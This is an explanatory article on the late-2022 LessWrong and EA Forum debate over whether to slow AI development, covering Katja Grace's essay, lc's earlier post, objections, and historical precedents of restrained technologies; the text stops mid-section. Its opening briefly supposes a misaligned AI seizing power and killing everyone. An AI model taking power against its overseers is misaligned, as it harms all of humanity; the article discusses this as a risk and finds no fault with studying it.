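# The late-2022 LessWrong debate over deliberately slowing down AI development

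## What was the debate about, and why did it open in late 2022?

In late December 2022, writers on the internet forum LessWrong argued over whether people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity should try to slow its development. The argument started from Katja Grace's long essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published on 22 December. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set up LessWrong in 2009 for essays on clear thinking, and it grew into one of the main places where people discuss catastrophic risks from AI. Grace was the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a small group in Berkeley, California, that collects evidence on when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do.

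A few terms recur throughout. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AI lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models. The two mentioned most often in 2022 were OpenAI and DeepMind, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful and uses compute, the processing power needed to train or run a system. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and writers whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI.

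That community fears that if capabilities researchers reach AGI before alignment researchers know how to control it, a system more capable than people, with aims nobody chose, might take power and kill everyone. One can lower that risk by speeding up alignment research or by slowing AI development to give it more time. Grace thought her colleagues had put enormous effort into speeding up alignment research and had hardly considered slowing AI development.

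She used "slowdown" to mean any deliberate reduction in the speed of risky AI development. This included a general fall in AI funding, a shift of people and money from riskier work, such as very large models, to other projects, and a halt on some category of research until there is strong confidence that it is safe. Such a halt could become permanent if the systems are inherently unsafe. A pause, which is narrower, stops a defined class of training or research for a stated time or until a condition is met.

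Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, thought this definition was too wide. He was commenting on peterhartree (2022), *Katja Grace: Let's think about slowing down AI*, a copy of Grace's post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work. Brundage thought that limits on compute, care in deployment, agreed best practices and moving staff to safety work were too different to share a label, and that many of them were already happening. He wanted to reserve "slowing down AI" for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, whether or not anyone deploys them. Another reader replied that holding back deployment does slow that improvement, because it cuts the labs' funding. Brundage doubted this because cheaper compute had historically come from the wider chip industry, including chips for video games, and Google seemed to treat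 DeepMind as a long-term investment, though he acknowledged that both things might change.

Participants disagreed about what "slowdown" meant, and the definition affects how feasible or neglected it looks. Some slowdown in the broad sense is already under way, which makes it look ordinary and feasible. Slowdown in the narrow sense looks neglected, and Brundage, who had no stake in Grace's argument, agreed with her that few people were working on it.

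### Why safety researchers avoided the idea

Many people in the community already thought they shouldn't speed AI up, for example by devoting a career or a fortune to capabilities research. But when the question was whether to actively slow it down, the usual answer in Grace's experience was "of course not", and nobody thought about it further. She didn't see anyone working to slow AI now and calling it that, though she granted that people seriously considered related ideas, such as favouring safer lines of research over more dangerous ones, or coordinating a slowdown later, when labs were about to deploy a dangerous system. She noted that she was going by her own conversations, and that things might look different in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley.

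The oldest reason people neglected slowdown was a plan that seemed to make it unnecessary. If the first AGI were powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, a careful team that solved alignment and got there first could protect the world without having to persuade a government or a rival. Grace parodied the history of this plan. In her version, people spend a decade and a half trying to build a perfectly good superintelligence and then admit that it is hard. When asked whether they might instead try to stop the dangerous machine from being built, they answer that coordinating so many humans is unrealistic. Grace thought people were applying different standards of ambition to the two tasks, and that it was far from obvious which was harder.

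Friendships with people at AI labs were another obstacle to campaigning for a slowdown. In August 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as members of one "fossil fuel community". In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) version, Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He suggested that AI safety already worked like that, so campaigning for slower progress would mean turning on friends whose goodwill might decide whether a lab took safety seriously. One participant in an EA Forum exchange, in *agrippa's shortform*, took a similar view. They were "enormously glad" to have safety-conscious researchers inside DeepMind and OpenAI and thought ostracising them would be a huge error. The reply was that insiders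 seemed useful, but that it was hard to imagine what a well-meaning physicist inside the Manhattan Project could have done to lower the risk of nuclear war.

Grace suspected that the phrase "slow down AI" also put her colleagues off because it made them picture industrial sabotage, terrorism, or an unrealistically complete global agreement. She thought they dismissed the idea before considering more mundane options, such as lobbying labs to agree on when they would hold back a model.

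Grace also listed some less creditable motives that she had met or thought she had noticed. A person who expects aligned AI to bring very long and happy lives may not want to die just before it arrives. People who are grateful for technology dislike siding with the Luddites, and working out how minds function is so absorbing that staying out of it feels wrong. Getting in the way of someone else's project feels hostile. Grace also made a "weak guess" that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so they count a temporary delay as no delay and a regulation that misses one dangerous project as worthless. This seems the most useful item on her list, because several of the objections below lose much of their strength once someone asks how large the effect would be.

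### lc's post of April 2022

A pseudonymous LessWrong user, lc (2022), had made Grace's complaint earlier and more angrily in *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, posted on 5 April 2022. Three days before that, Yudkowsky had announced in "Death With Dignity" that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment group he founded, no longer expected humanity to survive. lc asked what a person who believed this ought to do.

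The post begins with Israel and Iran. Israel fears that Iran will build nuclear weapons and use them. It has built missile defences, but it is a small country and doesn't trust defence alone, so it also tries to delay the Iranian programme by getting allies to impose sanctions, sabotaging facilities and trying to talk nuclear scientists into defecting. lc wrote that an Israeli planner would not be impressed by the argument that Iran will get the bomb eventually anyway. Iran might never get it, or may get it only after the people now living in Israel have died. Even if the bomb is coming soon, each day of delay is another day that everyone in the country gets to live. lc mostly dismissed the worry that pressure might harden Iran's resolve, because Iran was already building the weapon and attempts to discourage people generally work.

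In this comparison, alignment research corresponds to missile defence. Many LessWrong readers thought AGI was a worse prospect than a nuclear Iran, and some of them also expected alignment research to fail. Those people, lc reasoned, should have been the most eager to persuade leading AI researchers to stop. Yet lc had learned informally that "this sort of thinking is quasi-taboo". The goal, lc argued, was to prevent or delay a catastrophe, and people who worked only on the mathematics of alignment were limiting themselves to "the minigame".

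lc had tried it once. EleutherAI was a collective that trained large language models (AI systems that learn from great quantities of text to produce more of it) and gave them away freely. Many of its members accepted that AGI was dangerous and did the work regardless. lc went into the alignment channel of the group's chat server, told them what they were doing to everyone's chances, and argued politely with them for an hour or so. Some members conceded that publishing one particular technical advance had been a bad idea. Some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy liking for publishing clever things whatever the danger. Soon afterwards the group began using its models for alignment research.

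This is weak evidence. lc admitted to having no idea whether the conversation had helped in the long run, and the group might have taken these steps anyway, since it had already alluded to them in the standard post it gave to critics. lc proposed an organisation to do this properly, by testing different approaches against each other, talking to researchers more than once, and helping those who wanted to leave find other careers. lc did not feel up to founding it and begged somebody else to.

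Some commenters pointed out that EleutherAI's members had already half agreed with lc, unlike most capabilities researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI. If outreach persuaded only people who were already worried, the labs would lose the very people one would want there. Others objected to the comparison with Iran, which has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, whereas AI has so many researchers, labs and chips that others would fill any gap. The reply in the thread was that only a few labs were really moving the field towards AGI, through insights they then published, though the strategy would be hopeless once compute was the only thing anybody lacked.

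Commenters disagreed about whether slowing down AI was a "taboo" subject. One, who had discussed the idea with various people on and off for five years, pointed out that disagreeing with something is different from forbidding it. lc apparently accepted this and withdrew the word, saying that raising the subject had met "a lot of weird resistance". But another reader did feel inhibited, in a way that was hard to put into words but was much like asking a stranger a silly question. Someone else described a rule against making enemies of powerful groups, which people strongly enforced but never stated. These accounts come from people who chose to comment, so they don't settle how common the feeling was. They fit a community in which people talked about slowdown privately and mostly rejected it, and few wanted to argue for it in public, so "near-taboo" is fair in that sense.

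Some of the silence was also deliberate. One commenter had long been persuaded by a comparison with climate change. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists are close to unanimous. With AGI, the acknowledged experts work for the industry, as if petroleum engineers were the only authorities on the climate. The commenter had therefore thought the best hope was to convince the industry from within, which meant not antagonising it and not calling for bans yet. Another commenter said people who worked on AI policy had a similar reason for caution. They hoped to be the experts a government would turn to in a crisis, and a record of grassroots agitation might make the government trust them less.

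By the spring of 2022, months before the public had heard of ChatGPT, the first of these two had changed sides. Their median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left less time for quiet persuasion. They also now doubted that a ban would get easier as the danger became clearer.

### From spring to December

lc's post ranked first on LessWrong's list of posts for April 2022, with 678 points, 301 more than the next post, in a copy of the list dated 3 February 2025. (Points are votes for a post minus votes against it, with established users' votes counting for more.) One commenter wondered whether the consensus against the idea was real, if so many people agreed with a post attacking that consensus. But the 678 points include almost three years of voting, during which attitudes shifted a good deal, so they are a poor measure of opinion in April 2022.

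Alexander's essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" followed on 8 August, and the podcast reading came out the next day. The essay gave reasons for caution that Grace could answer, and she opened her own list of objections with three of his. In November, a post called "Ways to buy time" appeared on LessWrong and got little attention. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use, and millions of people who had never read about alignment talked with a large language model.

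People were arguing about slowing down AI before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have caused the whole debate. Grace wrote on 22 December that she had been arguing about slowdown with people "over the past many months", and that arguing in person had coincided with their moving towards her view. She made the same complaint lc had made in April, and credited lc with spotting the quasi-taboo. Pessimism about alignment and shorter estimates of the time left had made opinion inside the community less fixed well before ChatGPT. The chatbot probably widened the audience more than it changed the argument, by making rapid progress in AI visible to people outside.

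peterhartree linked the essay on the EA Forum within hours of its publication, early on 23 December, and Grace posted it there herself that evening. On 26 December Matthew Barnett, another LessWrong writer, published a reply that raised doubts about the allies a slowdown campaign might attract.

By 22 April 2025, Grace's essay had 551 points and 182 comments, according to a copy of LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI*, a page of the forum's posts on the subject, stored that day. Only lc's post had more points on that page, with 679 points and 138 comments. By 15 December 2025, Grace's essay had 556 points on LessWrong, her own EA Forum copy had 339, and peterhartree's link had 84, according to the links under Rafael Harth's *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* (2022). These scores are high for the forum, and the subject alone does not explain them. Two lists of reasons why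 stopping AGI was feasible, posted on LessWrong on 24 December 2022, two days after Grace's essay, had 6 points and 1 point by April 2025.

Grace set out ten objections that she had read or heard, three from Alexander and seven from elsewhere. With Barnett's added, the main ones come to this:

- A slowdown would hold back the most careful labs and countries, and less careful ones would build AGI first.
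- Campaigning against AI labs would cost safety researchers the friendships through which they influence those labs.
- Slower progress now could mean a faster and more dangerous jump later, for instance if unused compute piles up in the meantime (a "hardware overhang").
- Too many people would need convincing, regulators would not understand what they were regulating, and allies who oppose AI for other reasons might push for the wrong rules.
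- Delay would gain only a few years, and would postpone whatever help advanced AI could give against other threats to human survival.

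## What was Katja Grace's case for considering a slowdown?

Grace mainly argued that people who fear extinction from AI should do a decent amount of thinking before they write off the whole range of options for slowing it. She thought they should start from a strong "probably" when they ask whether to slow some AI research. She had no strong view on whether anyone should take any particular step, and at the end of the essay she still "could go either way" on whether any near-term measure was a good idea, though her tentative guess was yes.

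Grace had to meet only a low bar, which was to show that the usual reasons for ignoring the idea of a slowdown don't settle the matter. She didn't have to show that a slowdown would work, so a reader could accept every argument in the essay and still oppose every actual proposal to slow AI.

Besides complaining that Grace's definition put very different measures under one label, Brundage made a second criticism that bears more directly on her thesis. In a comment under the link that peterhartree posted, he agreed with many of her specific points but thought that many of her arguments corrected misconceptions about whether AI policy in general is feasible and worth doing, and weren't about slowing down in particular.

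Much of Grace's evidence that societies can restrain a technology would equally support a safety standard that slows nothing. This doesn't weaken her thesis much, because she was answering people who had dismissed the whole range of options at once. But evidence for one measure can't be used to support another. Even if scientists can keep a dangerous result out of the journals, governments may not be able to limit compute.

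Brundage also told Seo Sanghyeon, the reader who thought that holding back deployment would slow AI, that restraint is a matter of degree. A company can deploy the same system more or less safely, and companies can agree more or less closely on good practice. He thought that safety in late 2022 was mostly limited by a shortage of good ideas and people to carry them out, so labs could show much more restraint without stopping deployment or seriously hurting their own interests. If he was right, some of what Grace wanted could be achieved without much of a slowdown in his narrower sense.

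### The double standard

Grace said that perhaps her strongest view was that her colleagues were less ambitious about slowing AI down than about alignment. In her account, they made enormous efforts to overcome enormous obstacles in alignment, but gave up on slowing AI down as soon as they saw obstacles to it.

Grace thought her colleagues had a "can't do attitude" about slowing down AI, which she illustrated with the example of inviting a friend to the beach. Some friends will make the trip happen without towels, transport or even a beach. Others have everything they need, but mention that a package is coming, that it might be windy, and that their jacket needs washing. Once you have solved those problems, they notice that it is nearly dinner time. She wrote that if Yudkowsky had brought the same attitude to alignment in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up, and there would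 be no AI safety community.

This is a good argument for considering a slowdown, but a weaker one for working on it. People who spend years on one very hard problem don't have to put the same effort into another, and they may have been too hopeful about the first or be better suited to it. One LessWrong commenter suspected that many people in AI safety had little experience of politics, disliked it, and had a low opinion of what governments can do. The commenter thought they were probably right that political action wasn't their comparative advantage, but probably wrong to conclude that they should avoid it.

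### Technologies that people leave alone

Grace saw behind the can't-do attitude a belief that technology follows a fixed path, which makes trying to slow any part of it seem both futile and extreme. She linked this belief to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the technological completion conjecture in *Superintelligence* (2014). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. It doesn't specify when, so someone could accept it and still think that a given technology might arrive thirty years later than it otherwise would.

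Grace's first answer was that people don't build most of the machines they could, because most would be worthless. Her example was a machine that sprays excrement into its user's eyes, which nobody needs a treaty to prevent. She argued that if an unaligned superintelligence would very probably destroy the world as soon as its makers gave it a task, it would be at least as useless to them as the spraying machine. They might build it by mistake, but no deep economic force would push them to build it.

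A commenter on LessWrong pointed out a weakness in this argument. Labs repeatedly decide whether to build a system one per cent better than the current best, rather than deciding once whether to build a superintelligence. The usual result is prettier pictures or more accurate protein predictions, and nobody dies. Each step is worth taking until the one that kills everyone, and nobody knows which step that is. Labs therefore have a real economic incentive to move towards the dangerous system, because the systems along the way are useful.

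Grace knew that decision-makers might still see value in AI, since they might misjudge the danger or care more about a chance at scientific success than about later harm. So she also listed technologies that, by her guess, were valuable but that people had held back out of concern for safety or ethics. The list included nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and the genetic modification of people, geoengineering, new recreational drugs, several kinds of weapon, and much medical research. She gave each a line or two, and drew partly on a researcher's spreadsheet and on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. She concluded that people commonly slow technologies down, even out of excessive caution.

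Her last piece of evidence was the delay in developing penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illness in 1930 alone. Grace inferred that economic forces are weaker than people tend to think. The example shows that a hugely valuable technology can go unused for a decade, but it is less informative about technologies that investors have already noticed, as they had noticed AI by 2022.

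### The means she had in mind

Against her colleagues' more alarming pictures of a slowdown, Grace listed ten ordinary means, some of which people in the community already accepted:

- not advancing AI oneself, for instance by devoting a career or millions of dollars to it
- persuading researchers, funders, chip makers and institutions to stop advancing it
- getting those people to stop even if they aren't persuaded, through negotiation, payment or public criticism
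- warning the public, through demonstrations of the risk, television, opinion pieces and science fiction
- helping researchers who already think their work might kill everyone to stop together
- moving people and investment from large, poorly understood systems to work on understanding them
- writing down precautions for labs to take in well-defined future situations, and organising the labs to agree on them
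- reducing the compute available for AI, through rules on production and trade or through the choices of sellers
- choosing policies at one lab that slow other labs, such as publishing less useful research
- changing scientific publishing so that researchers get credit for a result without spreading the details

Anyone badly placed to do one of these things could talk to somebody better placed.

The last item has a wartime precedent. Around 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Authors sometimes sent a paper to a journal to establish that they had made the discovery first, and asked the journal to delay publication indefinitely. Szilard also suggested giving scientists funding to make up for the credit they gave up, though Grace wasn't sure anyone had done this.

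The list makes slowing down AI seem ordinary, since a funder can change a grant and an editor can change a policy without worldwide agreement. But the measures vary widely in strength. A researcher who declines a job slows AI very little, especially if someone similar takes it, while serious limits on compute would need governments to act. Grace described what each measure might look like but mostly didn't estimate how much time it would gain.

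She also thought her colleagues had too narrow an idea of coordination. They imagined every country signing an agreement that each then had a reason to break. She gave examples of coordination that needs no such agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, because people know it is bad for them. Hardly anyone wears Victorian dress, even among those who think it more beautiful than modern clothes, because it would now be weird. Some norms of polite speech persist with few sincere believers, because people fear being punished for failing to punish others. If AI is dangerous enough to be a bad bet for each person who might build it, Grace argued, spreading accurate information could do much to stop people building it. If that failed, stigma or similar local laws in many countries might have the same effect without central organisation.

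The sand example depends on people agreeing about the danger, and on the danger falling on whoever eats the sand. With AI, people disagree about the danger, and the benefits come before any harm. The Victorian dress example may be closer, since the norm holds even for people who would gain by breaking it, but they would gain little.

### How well do the precedents hold up?

The value of a precedent depends on how closely it resembles AI, including in how much profit or military advantage people gave up and how easily others could catch someone who carried on.

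Grace's most direct model was the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. By her account, the early researchers organised the moratorium themselves and then moved to lasting guidelines that prohibited certain experiments, a process she associated with the Asilomar Conference of 1975. She wanted AI labs to draw up similar precautions. The moratorium was a pause in the strict sense, because the scientists agreed to stop and later resumed work under rules. But they did this while the field was new and before a biotechnology industry existed. The case is therefore much better evidence for a short pause that researchers choose than for a long one that outsiders impose on rich companies.

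Human genetic modification looks more like a race between countries. Grace thought it notable that states barely pursue it, even though it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. She took such cases as evidence that ethical ideas and social pressure cross borders. The restraint has mostly held, but it failed when a scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies, for which he went to prison. The competitive gain from genetic modification would also be slow, because edited children need to grow up before a country benefits from their abilities, whereas an AI system can be useful to its owner as soon as it is trained.

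Her starkest medical example was a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that she said kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. If so, a regulator held back a potentially very valuable technology for about three decades. But nobody knows whether a vaccine would have worked, so it's unclear how many deaths the ban caused. A drug company would also have captured only part of the vaccine's benefit. And the ban was easy to enforce in one respect, because a company can't very well hide trials from the agency that has to approve its vaccine.

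### What AI Impacts found

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, later examined some of these cases more carefully. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This is a harder test than the sand example. A lab that believed AI would kill its own staff would have a selfish reason to stop. But many AI developers don't believe in the risk of extinction, and the project also covers risks that the decision-maker doesn't believe in.

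Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied three cases. Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from them that April in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, a post now titled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* AI Impacts' list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what the world gave up.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Since when | What held it back |
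|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which would cool the planet deliberately | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany | Local opposition grew into national movements, accidents frightened people, and governments acted |
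| Challenge trials, which infect volunteers to test a vaccine | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for covid-19 | 1974 | Ethics boards get the blame for harm and little credit for benefits |

These estimates are accurate to the nearest power of ten at best. According to the 2023 summary, restricting nuclear power sometimes costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and challenge trials might have saved "many thousands" of lives by speeding up covid vaccines. Restraint was also partial, since researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, and France built nuclear plants while Italy banned them.

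Even so, the cases support Grace's central historical point that societies have turned down things of great value for decades at a time. Social norms were much of the reason, especially when they backed enforceable rules. AI Impacts imagined Pfizer infecting volunteers with covid in defiance of the FDA and medical ethics, and guessed that the company might not have survived the disgrace. An oil executive who sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to protect his business would look like a villain.

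Scientists have particular influence early on, when a field is small and governments defer to its apparent consensus. In geoengineering that influence was fragile, because one prestigious person could undo much of a decades-old norm against research. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

In the nuclear case, holding back deployment also held back development, as Seo Sanghyeon expected it would for AI in the exchange with Brundage. Reactors at first got cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and discouraged small experiments with design, so engineers learned more slowly how to build reactors cheaply and safely. In the United States, safety oversight raised construction costs about tenfold. AI Impacts was very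 uncertain whether the same would happen with AI, because a lab might get most of the way to a dangerous system without deploying much.

The biggest doubt about all three cases is who would have captured the value. AI Impacts couldn't tell whether the temptation was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been better public health, which companies can't charge for, and Pfizer might have gained little from selling its vaccine two months earlier. Geoengineering is the best case for real temptation. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), which studied the option of releasing particles in the stratosphere, put the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to a single large country at tens of billions or more. But those benefits wouldn't arrive until the middle of the century, so governments have had little reason to hurry.

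AI companies can charge for what they make. By April 2023 Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and total funding for AI was roughly $100 billion a year. AI Impacts expected developers to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, though it was unsure about the comparison with drugs. A reader of the AI Impacts post thought drugs were the better model in another way, because regulators supervise how companies develop and test drugs as well as what they sell. An AI system might be dangerous while its makers are still training it, so rules on the finished product could come too late.

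Detection is harder with AI as well. Inspectors can see early on that someone is building a nuclear plant, but they may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. The nuclear experience will be a better guide if powerful AI needs large sites and easily tracked equipment than if people can build it on a small scale with common hardware.

Restraint has to work better for AI than it did for nuclear power if it is to prevent a catastrophe. The risk from nuclear power is roughly proportional to the number of plants, so a rule that prevents most plants prevents most of the risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, rules that effective wouldn't be enough to prevent a catastrophe, but they could delay it, which is most of what Grace was asking people to consider.

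#### Weapons and entrenched industries

None of the three cases involved much military advantage, and the record of restraint is worse for technologies that offered one. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the world had held back productive uses of nuclear technology while doing comparatively little to stop destructive ones. The commenter feared that the same would happen with AI, with armed forces getting the systems that plan against adversaries and everybody else losing the benefits.

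Grace cited nuclear non-proliferation as an impressive piece of coordination. Another commenter replied that five states had the bomb before the treaty, about four more have acquired it since, and the treaty didn't stop the superpowers from accumulating thousands of warheads. That limited success has been good enough so far because the first use of a bomb doesn't destroy the world. Grace also listed biological weapons, which are a warning about secrecy. When AI Impacts looked for a government that had done something widely condemned because it thought it could get away with it, the Soviet biological weapons programme was the first example that came to mind.

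Commenters also argued about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities to study it. The danger is obvious, the research has few powerful supporters, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people, yet the US government had resumed funding it after a pause. The commenter who raised this said it had made them more cynical about nearly everything. Another replied that the government was already treating AI differently, since it had imposed costly and unprecedented controls on selling AI chips to China. Those controls show that a government will act forcefully on AI, but they were meant to slow a rival, so they don't show that a country will slow its own AI development.

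One participant doubted that public unease would do much about AI, because the public worries more about climate change and nuclear war, yet fossil fuels and nuclear arsenals remain. A commenter replied that governments had slowed genetically modified crops even though people felt less strongly about them than they now do about the climate. The commenter's explanation was that a new technology is easier to restrict than one the economy already depends on. Replacing fossil fuels is slow and expensive because the whole economy uses them, while governments could restrict modified crops without much immediate cost because the crops were new. Nuclear power was in between, since countries kept their existing plants but built far fewer new ones. The commenter admitted that nuclear arsenals don't fit the pattern, because governments could have stopped expanding them but didn't.

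By this rule, AI was a mixed case in late 2022. No business depended on AGI, because nobody had built it. But many people had already staked their careers on research that might lead to it, and AI Impacts gave that as a reason why a taboo like the one that held back geoengineering might come too late. The rule favours acting on systems that don't yet exist over withdrawing ones that people use. It also implies that waiting makes a slowdown harder, since businesses would have more to give up with each new generation of AI they adopt.

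When AI Impacts last updated its own list of cases in October 2023, it had still not investigated most of those on Grace's list. It listed human genetic engineering, modified crops, fracking and the various weapons as "plausible" cases. So the evidence for restraint rests mainly on three studies by Grace's colleagues, who were candid about the studies' weaknesses but not independent of her.

Several of these examples look like mistakes. AI Impacts called public support for the current nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken", and people died while covid vaccines went through the usual trials. One critic on LessWrong used Grace's list against her for this reason, arguing that people could have pursued many of these technologies safely with money and coordination, but governments simply banned them instead. The precedents show that people can slow a valuable technology, but better case studies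 alone wouldn't show whether people slow the right ones.

### What a year or two would be worth

Yudkowsky had written that if DeepMind and Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Elsewhere he estimated that five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. Grace was willing to assume that any slowdown would be this short, and gave four reasons why a couple of years might still be worth a huge effort.

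Grace argued that alignment research and policy work would continue during a slowdown. A one-year delay would give humanity eight billion extra person-years, and if only a millionth of that went to something useful, that would be 8,000 person-years. International relations would also change, so a government that can't cooperate now might be able to later. Public opinion can shift quickly as evidence accumulates, as it did with covid in February 2020, so a one-year delay might create a decent chance of gaining several more years. Other things would also happen in that time, and Grace preferred doom after two years of random events to doom today.

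Some of these reasons depend on how pessimistic one is. If catastrophe is nearly certain, almost any disturbance improves the odds. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at five per cent can't assume this, because two years of random events might bring a war or a more reckless leading lab as easily as a treaty. The argument about research time depends less on pessimism, since it only requires that people use the extra years reasonably well. The point about public opinion also matters, because it means a short delay could lead to a longer one.

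Grace also doubted that a slowdown would last only a year or two. She had the impression that regulation and public distaste usually delay things for much longer, and the nuclear and geoengineering cases support this. She said little about the opposite fear, that AI research would never restart after a halt and people would never reach space. It sounded so wild to her that she thought she must be missing too much of the reasoning to argue against it.

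One commenter agreed that extra time is valuable but thought the essay was asking for it too early. The commenter guessed that a year in which safety researchers can work with fairly advanced AI might be worth ten times as much as a year with the systems of 2022, because they could test their ideas and would know better which kinds of system matter. Important people would also be more willing to slow down after a clear demonstration of danger. The commenter therefore thought the job for now was to prepare for a later slowdown, but also raised the counterargument that discarding bad theories and forming better ones takes years of sequential work, which extra staff at the end can't replace. Preparing for a later slowdown is still work on slowing AI, so the commenter in effect agreed that the subject deserves attention and disputed only the timing.

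A delay has a downside for people now alive, who may be hoping that advanced AI will extend their lives. Grace wasn't sure they would have to give that up. She thought existing AI techniques could probably help a lot with medicine and ageing, and might help more if researchers turned to narrow medical systems instead of general agents. She noted that others disagreed. She also denied that choosing between technologies makes anyone a Luddite, since a person can look forward to a high-tech future and still reject radioactive toothpaste.

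### Which course is the safe bet?

Grace's most general argument was that the less thought someone has given a question, the more they should stick to actions that are good on almost any view of the world. She thought slowing down a dangerous technology was such an action, whereas speeding up a race for it between superpowers looked good only on one detailed theory and would be terrible if that theory was wrong. Someone who has only just thought of taking out a large loan for a fancy car, for example, should probably drop the idea, while someone who has considered it for a month may know that theirs is the rare case where it makes sense. On AI, people seemed to her to have adopted the risky theory straight away and then stopped thinking.

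A LessWrong reader replied that many people around the US government would classify the two actions the opposite way. In the reader's account, they consider it obviously good to be ahead of China in every technology, and they see the danger of extinction from AI as the detailed theory that would be terrible to act on if it were wrong. A later reviewer on the site, who ranked the essay among the most important of 2022, had a similar worry, arguing that technological progress has been the main force behind humanity's success and so the presumption against stopping any technology should be very strong.

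I think these critics are right that history alone doesn't make slowing down the cautious choice.

Slowing a technology has often meant giving up benefits, as Grace's own list shows. She sets AI apart because of the claim that it might kill everyone, and anyone who rejects that claim has no reason to accept the distinction. Her argument works for people who already believe in the danger. Those were the readers she was writing for, and they had dismissed slowdown without much thought.

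Those readers found it harder to decide how to spend their time and money. One commenter observed that a group with limited resources should always fund safety research if doubling its speed takes fewer resources than halving the speed of AI progress. Grace did not estimate what either would take, and a funder choosing between them in December 2022 would have needed both estimates.

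## Would a slowdown only hand the lead to someone less careful?

Grace took the first objection on her list from Scott Alexander. As she summarised it, a campaign by the AI safety community would mostly slow AI in the United States, while developers elsewhere carried on at full speed. Their competence would then determine whether the world survived, and their values would determine what it was like if it did. The same could happen between companies, since criticism of people who advance AI would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful labs and let the reckless ones reach advanced AI first.

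The more powerful someone expects AI to be, the more this objection should worry them. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* rejects the objection, but it opens with the idea that the more important AI will be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. People who fear extinction from AI already think it will be extraordinarily powerful, so they can't easily say that it doesn't matter who has it.

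Yudkowsky made a different argument, that a slowdown would be nearly useless. He estimated that restraint would gain only a year or two, because graphics processors are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, which lets weaker and weaker developers build AGI. He thought that even if every powerful developer held back, this would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. But this gives nobody a reason to race, because he expected everyone to die whoever built AGI first, so on his view a careful lab would lose very little by giving up its lead. Grace also thought his stories assumed a world full of groups that either want to destroy it or are badly mistaken about what would destroy it, which she didn't take for granted.

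Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought a slowdown would probably most affect the developers who care most about safety. He imagined a public campaign that succeeded in limiting the compute of AGI companies. The limits might apply to companies that have AGI safety teams but not to companies that are sceptical of AGI and say they are just building powerful AI tools.

How serious this problem is depends on the method used to slow development. A law based on the compute used in a training run would apply to a company whatever it calls its product, so good drafting could close Shah's loophole within one country. The problem is harder to fix with persuasion, because appeals to conscience only work on researchers who share the worry, and many of the ordinary means on Grace's list are appeals of some kind. Another LessWrong commenter thought that most AI companies and their staff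 didn't take the risk seriously and spent almost nothing on it, so there was little point in asking them to give up very profitable work voluntarily. Even at the few companies that did more, the commenter had the impression that the most powerful people wanted to race for the lead, at least until they were near the brink or governments coordinated a slowdown. Companies might agree more readily to fund research that could demonstrate a danger, or to open their models to safety testing.

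The commenter who described AI progress as a series of one per cent improvements, each of which looks safe, also argued that the most optimistic developer sets the pace, even if nearly everyone else has good judgement. If 99 labs think the next step would do more harm than good and one lab disagrees, that lab will take the step unless some central authority can stop it. Another commenter expected better algorithms to let people train strong models on individual machines, which would greatly increase the number of people who could take such a step.

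### Grace's three games

Grace's main reply was that people call AI development an arms race without checking whether the incentives fit. In a game-theoretic arms race, each side does better by building weapons regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither built them. In her version, two players each decide whether to build weapons, which costs 1 unit. A player who ends the round with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has, which is 10 units.

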